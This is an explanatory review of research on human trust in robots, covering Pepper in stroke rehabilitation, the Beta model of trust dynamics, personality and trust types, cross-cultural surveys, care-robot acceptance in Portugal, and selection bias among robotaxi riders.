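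Seven of the nine patients who used the robot were satisfied with the exercises and believed the system was useful. The other two were dissatisfied and did not think it useful. Whether patients felt a benefit to their arm mattered more to their satisfaction than whether the robot made mistakes. Four of the nine considered its failures a problem, so at least two of them were satisfied anyway. One patient said that humans "also have bugs", while another complained of failures in almost every session.

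The researchers found no relation between patients' earlier experience with technology and their opinion of the system, apart from one case. This is weak evidence because most patients had similar backgrounds. Twelve of the 16 had used computers or smartphones or felt positive about new technology, and only three took a negative view. The interviews also did not distinguish between using technology and liking it, and using a smartphone teaches people little about robots. The result doesn't support training patients on other technology to prepare them for a robot, but a benefit is still possible.

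Emotional state was more closely related to patients' opinions. In the robot group, the two patients who were pessimistic about their recovery were also the two who were dissatisfied with the robot. One of them told the interviewer, "My life is over." There was no such pattern in the computer group. Despair could make a patient doubt that any treatment will help, including a robot, but an arm that isn't improving could also cause both the despair and the low opinion of Pepper.

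The interviewers asked patients whether they had felt unsafe but recorded only one relevant statement, from a patient who was willing to be left alone with the robot. Perhaps people stop thinking about their safety after several weeks with a robot that mostly talks and gestures. Patients trusted Pepper more for some things than for others. Seven of the nine thought it did its job well, but only four were positive about its social skills. Familiarity may have made their trust more specific, but the researchers would have needed to ask the same questions before the first session to be sure.

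The two groups differed most on whether the exercises had helped their arm. Seven of the nine patients in the robot group thought they had, compared with two of the seven in the computer group, although both groups did the same exercises. But the computer group was 14 years older on average, and the groups were so small that a few people could account for much of the difference.

### Novelty and dropout

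Pepper may also have seemed more helpful because it was new. One patient described the sessions with the robot as "interesting and entirely different" from other treatments. Interest can be mistaken for trust, since someone who has just bought a household robot may use it ten times a day to see what it does and give it high ratings for everything. When the novelty wears off, use and ratings may fall even though the robot works as well as before.

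Novelty can also lower trust. An unfamiliar robot may make people nervous, so their trust may rise as they get used to it, even if they learn nothing about its reliability. Researchers can't separate these effects from learning in a single session, so the rise in trust over Miller and colleagues' two approaches with TIAGo could reflect either or both. Researchers would need to keep measuring until people's trust ratings stopped changing, then check whether the ratings matched the robot's performance.

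The longer a study lasts, the more people leave it, and those who dislike the robot are probably the likeliest to go. Suppose that 20 households receive a robot. Ten of them rate their trust at 6 out of 7 and ten at 3, which gives an average of 4.5. Six months later, nine of the trusting households and three of the doubtful ones still use the robot and answer the questionnaire. If nobody has changed their mind, the average is now:

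(9 × 6 + 3 × 3) / 12 = 5.25

Trust seems to have risen by three-quarters of a point, but only the sample has changed.

Researchers can partly correct for this by comparing each household's later rating with its own first rating. In the example, this would show no change. But the comparison would still miss households that left because their trust collapsed, so researchers also need to ask people why they left.

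Even the stroke study, which lasted only a few weeks, lacks interviews with some patients. The researchers interviewed 16 of the 20 patients who had used the robot or the computer, and the other four were unavailable for medical or personal reasons. Ten of the 16 were satisfied with the exercises. The share of all 20 who were satisfied would be 50 per cent if the other four were all dissatisfied and 70 per cent if they were all satisfied. Patients with medical problems may well have been less hopeful than the rest, so the true share could be towards the lower end.

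### The Beta model of trust

To predict how familiarity changes trust, Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running count. The model is named after the Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1. It gives each person two numbers, *a* for good experience and *b* for bad experience, and predicts their trust as:

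trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each time the robot succeeds, *a* goes up by a fixed amount, and each time it fails, *b* goes up by another fixed amount. These amounts, called gains, can differ from person to person. So can the starting values of *a* and *b*, which reflect the person's earlier experience.

Suppose a success adds 1 to *a* and a failure adds 2 to *b*. A newcomer starts with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2, and an experienced user starts with *a* = 30 and *b* = 20. The robot then succeeds once and fails once.

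| | Newcomer | Experienced user |
|---|---|---|
| Trust at the start | 3 / 5 = 0.60 | 30 / 50 = 0.60 |
| After a success | 4 / 6 = 0.67 | 31 / 51 = 0.61 |
| After a failure | 4 / 8 = 0.50 | 31 / 53 = 0.58 |

The newcomer and the more experienced user start with equal trust in the robot, but the same two events change the newcomer's trust far more. In the model, whether a user's history is good or bad determines how high their trust is, and the amount of history determines how easily that trust changes. A trust questionnaire given before the two events would show no difference between the users.

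Guo and Yang chose this model because it has three properties that earlier experiments had found in people. Trust at any moment depends on trust just before, failures usually change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes with repeated use. In the model, a failure can change trust less than a success does when trust is already low, because there is little left to lose. For example, with a gain of 1 for successes and 2 for failures, trust of 0.20 (*a* = 2 and *b* = 8) rises to 0.27 after a success but falls only to 0.17 after a failure.

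The model also gives the level at which trust settles. If the robot succeeds with probability *r*, then over many tasks the starting values become negligible compared with everything that has been added since. Writing *s* for the gain from a success and *f* for the gain from a failure, trust approaches:

*r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

If *s* and *f* are equal, this is *r*, so familiarity makes trust match the robot's reliability. If a failure counts twice as much as a success, trust settles at 0.82 for a robot that works 90 per cent of the time and at 0.54 for one that works 70 per cent of the time. More contact will not correct this undertrust, because each new failure still counts double. Familiarity therefore makes trust steadier, but accurate only for people who give successes and failures equal weight.

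Steady trust can be a disadvantage if the robot changes. Suppose a software update makes a robot that worked nine times out of ten fail half of the time. An experienced user has *a* = 45 and *b* = 5, and a new colleague has *a* = 4.5 and *b* = 0.5, so both start with a trust of 0.90. After ten tasks with five failures, the new colleague's trust has fallen to 0.48, close to the robot's new success rate of 0.50. The experienced user's trust is still 0.77, which is too high, because it is based mostly on how the robot worked before the update.

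The model also has implications for training. A newcomer with *a* = 3 and *b* = 2 could watch 20 demonstrations of a robot that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. If the trainer shows a representative set of 16 successes and four failures, and the newcomer weighs them equally, trust rises to 0.76. If the trainer shows only successes, it rises to 0.92. Showing only successes would therefore leave people with too much trust, and later experience would take longer to correct it because the demonstrations also increase the total of *a* and *b*.

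Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones rather than physical robots. The participants steered the drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images, helped by automatic alerts that were 70, 80 or 90 per cent reliable. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the model combined the robot's record of successes and failures with a few of that person's ratings and the trust patterns of the other 38 people. Its typical error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, smaller than that of earlier models by Lee and Moray and by Xu and Dudek.

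The model leaves out the order of successes and failures, and the effect of apologies, both of which probably matter. It counts only the totals, so it predicts the same level of trust after a success followed by a failure as after a failure followed by a success. It therefore can't account for a bad first impression that outweighs later successes. It also can't account for apologies, because an apology is neither a success nor a failure at the task, yet people regained some of their trust in the four-legged robot that apologised for its failures.

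It also assumes that people see the robot's results for themselves. *TIP* (2023) adds second-hand experience in teams with several people and several robots, where a person can update their trust in a robot through a teammate who has worked with it. It includes a proof that trust still settles after many first-hand and second-hand experiences. Second-hand experience could matter a great deal for people who avoid a robot, because a colleague can tell them how well it works.

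### Three patterns of change

Guo and Yang found that not everyone's trust followed the model. They described three types of people, and Chung and Yang looked for them again in a larger experiment, *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024). Their 130 participants, with an average age of 22.6, did 100 10-second trials. In every trial, they used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target and reported whether any of four photographs from simulated drones showed a person, who counted as a threat. They could see only the circle or the photographs at any one time.

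A software detector announced "Danger" or "Clear" at the start of each trial. It was right in 62 to 70 per cent of trials, depending on the group. People could rely on this and stay with the circle, or switch to the photographs and check. After each trial, they learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

Chung and Yang fitted the Beta model to each person's ratings. They then used a standard clustering method to group people by their average trust and by how far their ratings departed from the model's predictions.

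| Type | People | Pattern of trust | Followed the detector without checking | Checked the photographs | Total score (out of 1,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | Fairly high, changing as the model predicts | 42% | 51% | 1,082 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | Low throughout | 18% | 78% | 963 |
| Oscillators | 14 | Swings widely | 40% | 54% | 1,087 |

The name "Bayesian decision maker" comes from Bayesian statistics, in which people revise a belief as evidence arrives. The oscillators are harder to interpret because they are mostly the people whose ratings the model predicted badly, so the group may include both people whose trust really fluctuated and people who moved the slider carelessly.

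Other researchers have also sorted people by how their trust changes. Chung and Yang cite a study by Bhat and colleagues that found the same three types with a system that was 85 per cent reliable. In Liu and colleagues' study of a vehicle's braking, a "confident" group started with more trust than a "skeptical" one, lost it more slowly after a failure and regained more of it.

The differences between disbelievers and Bayesian decision makers did not fade over the 100 trials. With the average starting values that Chung and Yang report, the model puts trust before the first trial at about 0.64 for Bayesian decision makers and 0.18 for disbelievers. If a detector is right 66 per cent of the time, the average gains imply that trust would settle at about 0.70 and 0.11 respectively. These calculations use group averages, so they may not describe any one person well. They suggest, however, that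 the gap would not close even after thousands of trials.

This counts against the view of Hoff and Bashir and of Kraus that people's dispositions matter less once they have seen a machine work. Everyone in this experiment found out after each trial whether the detector had been right, so Lee and See's explanation for lasting differences, that distrustful people avoid the machine and so learn nothing about it, does not fit either. The disbelievers apparently weighed this feedback differently. In the fitted model, a failure counted about 15 times as much as a success for them, while for Bayesian decision makers a success counted slightly more than a failure.

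Their distrust was partly reasonable. In the group with the 62 per cent detector, 36 of the 44 "Danger" warnings were false alarms, so a warning was right 18 per cent of the time. "Clear" was right 54 times out of 56. A well-calibrated person would have ignored most of the warnings and believed nearly every "Clear". A single trust rating cannot capture this difference, and Chung and Yang acknowledge that their model does not distinguish between kinds of correct answer or kinds of mistake.

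Disbelievers spent so much time on the photographs that they scored 562 out of 1,000 for tracking the circle, compared with 695 for Bayesian decision makers, and they were not reliably better at detecting threats. They were also more confident in their own performance, rating it 5.12 out of 7, compared with 4.07. This fits Lee and Moray's theory that people do a job themselves when their self-confidence exceeds their trust, but the researchers measured confidence only at the end, so the extra checking may instead have made the disbelievers more confident.

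### Predicting the type from seven characteristics

Before the experiment, Chung and Yang's participants completed a survey of 28 characteristics, including personality, mood, cultural values and attitudes to automation. Seven of the characteristics differed reliably between the types.

Disbelievers were more neurotic than Bayesian decision makers (3.09 compared with 2.67 out of 5). They were less inclined to think that autonomous systems would improve their work (5.24 compared with 5.73 out of 7) or that automation would perform almost perfectly. Oscillators scored higher than the others on positive mood, extraversion, intellect (wide interests and imagination) and masculinity, a cultural scale that measures belief in distinct roles for men and women.

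The survey measured risk propensity, which the studies of traits and physical robots did not. Disbelievers and Bayesian decision makers had almost the same average, 4.15 and 4.20 out of 9, so people who distrusted the detector throughout were not noticeably more cautious in general. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference, though. Oscillators averaged higher, at 4.83, but there were only 14 of them, so this difference could easily be chance. Propensity to trust and negative attitudes toward autonomous systems also differed little between the types. The survey did not cover desire for control, locus of control or prior experience.

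Testing 28 characteristics should produce one or two false positives by chance, so seven statistically significant differences suggest that some are real. It is unclear which ones, because none would pass the usual correction for 28 tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.002. The smallest p-value was 0.008.

Chung and Yang then tried to predict each person's type from the seven characteristics. They used a decision tree, a program that sorts people through a series of questions, such as whether their neuroticism score is above a certain value. It was correct for 70 per cent of people, but always guessing "Bayesian decision maker" would have been just as accurate, because 91 of the 130 participants were of that type.

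The tree is more useful than this comparison suggests because it can find the rarer types, which the simple guess never does. It identified 88 per cent of the disbelievers and all of the oscillators. If these percentages apply to the whole sample, it recognised 22 disbelievers and 14 oscillators, but in doing so it misclassified 36 Bayesian decision makers. About half of the people it picked out as unusual would therefore be Bayesian decision makers.

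The tree is probably less accurate with new people than the published 70.0 per cent. Chung and Yang say they trained it on 80 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest, which would be 26 people. But no number of correct predictions out of 26 gives 70.0 per cent, whereas 91 out of 130 does, so the figure seems to include people whose data they used to train the tree. They also chose the seven characteristics using everyone's data, including that of the people in the test. To find out how well the tree predicts, researchers would need to give the survey to new participants and record its predictions before they start the task.

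If the prediction held up, a company could adapt its training by showing disbelievers more of the machine's successes when the machine is reliable, and warning Bayesian decision makers when it is not. But if the tree wrongly classified someone as a disbeliever, the extra reassurance might lead them to trust a detector that is wrong a third of the time.

### Personality on a screen and in virtual reality

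The effect of a person's characteristics may also depend on how they experience the machine. In a 2025 comparison, 80 people flew a simulated mission on a computer screen and 87 others flew a version of it in virtual reality. Both groups piloted an aircraft past radar zones while four autonomous drones helped them inspect targets. They completed a personality questionnaire and rated their trust in the drones on a single seven-point question, first after training and again after the mission.

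Extraverts trusted the drones more before the mission, with a correlation of 0.32 in both the screen group and the separate virtual reality group. This relation was stronger than the ones Lim and colleagues found with the robot barista and Elson and colleagues found with Pepper. The participants were students, mostly Chinese, and the drones were simulated, so the difference from those studies could come from the people or from the machine.

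Emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, had a correlation of 0.29 with trust after the mission among people who did it on a screen, but only 0.05 among those who did it in virtual reality. The researchers suggest that personality matters less in virtual reality because the experience is so absorbing. However, the difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13). The groups also differed in other ways, including the share of women, which was 78 per cent in the screen group and 47 per cent in the virtual-reality group. The published averages cannot show which group trusted the drones more, because the researchers converted each group's ratings with a different formula.

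In both groups, trust before the mission best predicted trust after it, with correlations of 0.35 on the screen and 0.41 in virtual reality. Asking people beforehand how much they trust a drone may therefore be a better way to predict their trust after a mission than giving them a personality test.

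## Surveys and interviews

Most participants in the experiments were volunteers with the time and inclination to take part in research. Surveys can reach people who would never visit a robotics laboratory, and can reach enough of them to measure modest correlations precisely. However, most respondents have never used the robot they are asked about and have nothing at stake when they answer.

This limits the kind of trust a survey can measure. People who have never interacted with a robot cannot report dynamic learned trust, though they can report initial learned trust if they have seen a picture or video of it. If the question is about "robots" in general, their answers mostly reflect their propensity to trust, their negative attitudes toward robots, or something they read recently.

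Survey respondents' mood may matter too. *Mapping trust and cultural dimensions in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review (Cirasa and Conti, 2025), cites five experiments by Dunn and Schweitzer (2005) on trust between people. Happiness and gratitude raised trust and anger lowered it, unless people knew where the feeling came from or knew the other person very well. Respondents do not know the robot at all, so a passing mood could easily affect their ratings.

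### German workers

Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, surveyed 1,151 people about collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people in factories. The respondents' ages and genders matched those of the German working population. A sample this large gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation as small as about 0.08, whereas most laboratory studies would miss one of 0.20.

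Women trusted robots slightly less than men did (a rank correlation of 0.16), and age had no relation with trust. Self-efficacy in using technology had the strongest relation with trust, a correlation of 0.49. Its 95 per cent interval, 0.44 to 0.53, is much narrower than the intervals from Miller and colleagues' 28 volunteers.

This self-efficacy questionnaire measures something close to locus of control. Its German name translates as "control beliefs in dealing with technology", and one of its statements is "I can solve many of the technical problems I encounter on my own." The correlation is therefore some of the best evidence that people who feel able to influence machines trust robots more. However, participants answered both questionnaires in the same sitting, which may have inflated the correlation.

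The result is compatible with Lee and Moray's theory that self-confident people rely on machines less, because the theory is about confidence in doing the job by hand. A worker who is good at fitting car doors may see little need for a robot, while one who is good at fixing machines may worry less about what happens when the robot goes wrong, and some workers have both skills.

### News about robots

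Brauner and colleagues then gave each person one of six invented newspaper articles about robots in factories. The articles covered safety, job security or workers' autonomy, and each topic had a positive and a negative version. The positive safety article reported that severe injuries could fall by 30 per cent, and the negative one that they could rise by 30 per cent. Afterwards, everyone rated collaborative robots in general.

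| Rating of collaborative robots (0–100) | After a negative article | After a positive article | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 61.4 | 0.31 |
| Benefits | 62.8 | 64.8 | 0.11 |
| Overall value | 56.8 | 60.0 | 0.16 |

The paper labels the first row "perceived risks", but the answers to the individual statements show that higher scores mean people thought the robots were safer.

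One short article changed perceived safety by almost a third of a standard deviation and the other ratings by less. Readers had some reason to change their minds, since the two versions differed in their claims, not just their wording. Some may also have repeated what they had just read. It is unknown how long the change lasted, because readers gave their ratings right after reading.

The experiment cannot show whether the articles changed trust, because people rated their trust in robots before reading them. People with more trust in robots saw less risk and more benefit after both kinds of article. In Mayer and colleagues' model, news of factory accidents could raise perceived risk without changing what anyone thinks of a particular robot. To test this, researchers would have to ask about trust again after people read the articles.

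Brauner and colleagues also conclude that negative articles make risk a "dealbreaker", meaning that benefits count for less when people perceive a lot of risk. Their own figures suggest the opposite. For people who read a negative article, the fitted equation is:

value = −0.091 + 0.687 × safety + 0.630 × benefits − 0.324 × safety × benefits

With the average ratings of 0.558 for safety and 0.628 for benefits, the equation gives 0.574, close to the actual average of 0.568. If the first rating measured risk and had a negative sign, as in the paper's main table, the result would be below zero, which is impossible on this scale. The last term therefore means that benefits add less the safer people think the robots are. For example, a worker who fears the robot may accept it mainly because it takes over heavy lifting.

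### Working beside a robot

Brauner and colleagues asked people whether they worked with robots but did not report how the answers related to trust or perceived risk. Schneiders and Papachristos surveyed 94 people about industrial robots and compared those who worked with robots to those who did not. Workers with experience of robots acknowledged that robots can eliminate jobs, but they believed more strongly than others that robots also create new ones.

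Experience at work may have given them this more favourable view, but the comparison leaves out people who lost a job to a robot and now work somewhere without one. They have experience of robots and may think poorly of them. Workers who hated the robot may also have moved to another department. Opinions about jobs also differ from trust, since a welder may fear for his job because he trusts a robot arm to weld perfectly.

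The setting also affects how people without experience of robots answer. Biermann, Brauner and Ziefle (2020), in *How context and design shape human-robot trust and attributions*, gave 228 people descriptions of robots in factories and in care. People were more willing to work with the factory robots, and in factories they trusted robots that looked like machines more than robots that looked human. People who say they trust robots may be thinking of a factory arm, so their answers may be a poor guide to how they would react to a hospital robot that lifts them out of bed.

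### Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom

*Measuring Human's Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction* (Alzahrani, 2025) compared 18 people in Saudi Arabia with 18 in the United Kingdom. This work was first published in 2022. Participants watched videos of a robot dog guiding a blind person, a remotely operated robot helping a doctor examine a patient, and a robot working on a factory assembly line. They rated their trust in each robot, then discussed in groups of three what affected it. The table shows how often some of these factors came up.

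| Factor | Saudi Arabia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability (whether a person can take over or stop the robot) | 5 | 5 |
| Risk | 1 | 8 |
| Consistency | 0 | 7 |
| Usability | 0 | 4 |
| Familiarity | 1 | 4 |
| The robot's battery or other energy source | 6 | 2 |

Saudi and British participants mentioned controllability equally often. Saudi participants mentioned it for all three robots, and British participants for the medical and factory robots but not the guide dog. One Saudi participant trusted the medical robot because a healthcare worker could step in and stop it, which is a different kind of reassurance from being able to stop it oneself.

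Risk and consistency show the largest differences. If the 36 people had spoken independently, chance would produce a gap as large as the one for risk about 2 per cent of the time. But they spoke in groups of three, where one person's worry about a busy road can prompt the other two to mention it. The gap in usability could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.10).

British participants mentioned risk more often than Saudi participants and also gave higher trust ratings. The average for the medical robot was 77 per cent in the United Kingdom and 66 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Talking about risk is therefore not a sign of distrust, which is consistent with Mayer and colleagues' distinction between trust and perceived risk. Alzahrani reports that British participants trusted all three robots reliably more, but the published averages and standard deviations support this only for the medical robot. The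 British and Saudi averages were 78 and 76 per cent for the guide dog and 82 and 78 per cent for the factory robot, and such differences would often arise by chance.

These groups are also poor samples of the two cultures. All the participants were computer-science academics or postgraduates, and the Saudi participants were seven years older on average.

Cirasa and Conti searched for studies of trust and culture in human–robot interaction published since 2015. Only seven of 104 articles met their criteria. All seven treated culture as nationality, and none involved a physical robot. People of one nationality can differ a great deal in religion, language and wealth, and samples from different countries can differ in age or education, so comparing national averages does not show what causes a difference in trust.

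Studies outside that group of seven suggest that the differences are real in some cases. Cirasa and Conti cite Chien and colleagues (2016), who found that people from Western cultures initially trusted robots more than people from Middle Eastern and Latin American cultures, who also took longer to build trust. This matches the direction of Alzahrani's results. Cirasa and Conti also cite Evers and colleagues (2008), who found that Chinese participants were more comfortable with robots than American participants and felt more in control. Culture may affect trust partly through the sense of control, though a difference in averages between two countries does not establish this.

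### Generations in Portugal

In *Generational Differences in the Acceptance of Care Robots Among Portuguese Adults*, Tavares de Carvalho, Raimundo and Piçarra (2026) surveyed 217 people in the Lisbon area about robots that care for older adults. The youngest group found robots scarier than the oldest group did. People aged 18 to 29 gave the statement "I find robots scary" an average of 3.51 out of 5, while those aged about 62 and over gave it 2.27.

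Trust in a robot's advice averaged 2.55, below the midpoint of the scale, and did not differ reliably between generations. So one group can be much more frightened of robots than another without clearly trusting robots' advice less. But the oldest group had only 26 people and the youngest group had 123, so comparing them could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. The researchers also compared only group averages, so the most frightened people within each generation may still have trusted robots least.

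The difference in fear may have little to do with age itself. Most of the young respondents were students recruited from courses in healthcare, marketing and hospitality. The older respondents were people in Lisbon who agreed to complete an online questionnaire, and they may be more comfortable with technology than others their age. Older people are also closer to needing a care robot. If they imagine a robot bathing them, they may compare it with a stranger or an embarrassed son doing so, while a 20-year-old would find the idea unnecessary and unpleasant.

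The task mattered more than the generation. People rated how much they would like a robot to do various things for them, from 1 to 5:

| Task | Average |
|---|---|
| Cleaning the house | 4.19 |
| Doing the laundry | 3.99 |
| Preparing meals | 3.46 |
| Taking care of medication | 2.92 |
| Managing finances | 2.84 |
| Keeping the person company | 2.53 |
| Bathing | 2.27 |

The average ratings for cleaning and bathing differ by almost 2 points, while the youngest and oldest groups differ by about 1 point on bathing (1.92 and 2.93). The abstract lists medication among the accepted tasks, but its average is slightly below the neutral point of 3. The ranking roughly follows how much harm a mistake would do. Missing some dust harms nobody, but a wrong pill or a fall in the bath could cause serious harm.

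Potential harm doesn't fully explain the scores, because a robot that keeps someone company scored low even though it can do little damage. People agreed that a robot could help them with many things (3.59) but doubted that it would understand them (2.64).

Other research on older adults points the opposite way. Gul and colleagues cite work suggesting that older people are more likely to express distrust of new technology, perhaps because they overestimate what robots can do and are then disappointed, or because designers rarely consult them. But the studies in their own review, published between 2013 and 2024, took place mostly in laboratories, and many included only healthy older people, who are much less vulnerable when they can leave the laboratory than people who need a robot's help to get to the toilet.

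### What people say when they refuse a robot

A questionnaire score does not show why a person dislikes the idea of a robot, or guarantee that someone who likes the idea will let one into the house. Interviews can uncover reasons that the questionnaire's designers did not think to include. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies in which people used social robots at home for between two days and four years. In 29 of the studies, researchers collected people's own accounts or other qualitative evidence. The robots included Pepper and Paro, a robotic seal.

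In 11 of the studies, people thought the robot was useful for others but not for themselves. They said that it was for older, lonelier people, or that they had friends and real pets. The researchers call this the allo-enhancement effect. It doesn't necessarily involve distrust. An 80-year-old woman may believe that the robot works perfectly but refuse it because accepting it would mean admitting that she is lonely. She would score high on a trust questionnaire even though she doesn't want the robot.

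Independence is a sensitive matter for many older adults. Gul and colleagues point out that asking for help can hurt a person's self-esteem, and they cite an Alzheimer's Association figure that 70 per cent of adults worry about being a burden on their children. A robot would relieve that worry for some people, since nobody has to drive over to bring the medicine, but it would remind others every day that they can no longer manage alone. Tavares de Carvalho and colleagues cite a study by Elsheikh and colleagues in which older adults feared, among other things, becoming dependent on social robots.

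Some people in Karaosmanoglu and colleagues' review disliked robots that looked like toys or were too lifelike, partly out of embarrassment about what others might think. In three studies, some men felt that doll-like or pet-like robots were not meant for them, and used them less or dropped out. Friends and relatives discouraged people from using the robot in six studies and encouraged them in 11. In the Portuguese survey, young people were more likely than those aged 46 to 61 to expect disapproval from people close to them (3.16 versus 2.72).

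Privacy was a barrier in seven of the 39 studies. A robot that finds its way around a home usually needs cameras, and one that responds to speech needs a microphone. People with privacy concerns may distrust the company rather than the robot. One of Alzahrani's Saudi participants said they would have little trust in a guide robot made by Facebook or Google, because "these two companies have a terrible reputation for privacy".

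Feeling in control of the robot encouraged its use in six studies, and lacking control discouraged it in two, whereas the robot's usefulness encouraged use in 36 studies and poor performance discouraged it in 23. As with de Souza and colleagues' list of factors, these counts do not show how much each reason matters. People may also fail to mention control when they have it, because they tend to notice a lack of control when they need to stop a robot, and most of the robots in these homes were small, slow or unable to move.

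Healthcare staff also want control. Tavares de Carvalho and colleagues cite research by Attard and Sultana in which professionals strongly preferred semi-autonomous robots, which leave some decisions to people, to fully autonomous ones. A nurse responsible for a patient has more reason than a visitor to want a veto, because the nurse will have to explain any mistake.

Familiarity with technology had mixed effects in the home studies. People with little technical skill generally found the robots harder to use, though in one study they overlooked flaws that more skilled people noticed. Skilled users sometimes expected too much and were disappointed, but if the robot was clumsy, their lower opinion of it was more accurate.

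Interviews have their own biases. In five studies, taking part affected how people treated the robot. Some felt obliged to use it, and others were careful with it because they did not want to break it. People may also give the interviewer a respectable reason, such as worry about their data, instead of the real one, such as fear that their neighbours would laugh at them. Most of the studies had fewer than 20 participants, so they can show that a reason exists but not how common it is.

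### Riders, buyers and everyone else

It is hard to tell how experience affects trust by comparing users with non-users, because people choose whether to become users. Driverless taxis are a clear example, though they are vehicles and not the kind of robot used in most studies of trust. Someone who already trusts automated technology is more likely to order one, so riders will trust driverless taxis more than non-riders do even if riding doesn't change their trust.

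Cirasa and Conti cite a survey by Tussyadiah and colleagues (2020), which asked American travellers about self-driving vehicles and robotic bartenders. People with more trust were more willing to use them, and their trust depended on their attitudes and general propensity to trust, which they had before any ride. News can also keep people away. Brauner and colleagues cite Wong (2019), who showed that reports of accidents make automated vehicles seem less safe than their records justify.

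A made-up city of 1,000 people shows how large the resulting gap could be. Before the taxis arrive, 500 residents rate their trust at 5 out of 7 and the other 500 at 3. Then 60 per cent of the first group take a ride, but only 10 per cent of the second. If nobody changes their mind, the averages are:

riders: (300 × 5 + 50 × 3) / 350 = 4.7

non-riders: (200 × 5 + 450 × 3) / 650 = 3.6

A survey would find that riders trust the taxis 1.1 points more, even though taking a ride in this city has no effect on trust. A company might advertise the difference as proof that one ride increases trust.

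People who ride in robot taxis may already differ from non-riders before their first trip. They may like risk more or perceive less of it. They may be younger, live in the part of the city the taxis serve, or have a friend who has tried one. Adjusting for age and income would remove some of the gap in trust, but the survey would also need to have measured propensity to trust and perceived risk before the first ride. Asking riders afterwards how they felt beforehand is a poor substitute, as it was in Sarkar and colleagues' study of the robot Baxter.

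A better design would ask people about their trust when they first download the taxi company's app and again after they have ridden. This would still miss people who would never download it. To include them, researchers could offer free rides to a randomly chosen half of a sample and compare that whole half, including those who never use the offer, with the other half. The difference would be smaller than the gap between riders and non-riders, but the rides would have caused it. Researchers should also count people who took only one ride, because dropout can distort a survey of regular customers just as it can a long-term study.

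The same problem will affect surveys of people who own humanoid robots, since the first buyers are likely to be wealthy, curious and unusually willing to have an unfamiliar machine at home. Surveys of people who do not own one avoid this problem but can only measure expectations. Tavares de Carvalho and colleagues cite a study by Ham and Maeng on humanoid robots for the home, in which trust mediated the relation between how useful people thought the robot would be and whether they wanted one. Wanting a robot could also lead people to persuade themselves that it is trustworthy.

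Survey answers also depend on what people imagine. The Portuguese respondents chose among six robots without having lived with them. For help with daily activities, 45 per cent of people aged 46 and over preferred Nadine, which looks like a real woman, compared with 25 per cent of those under 30. Living with a lifelike robot could make older people uneasy or younger people less afraid, and people cannot reliably predict such changes when answering a questionnaire.
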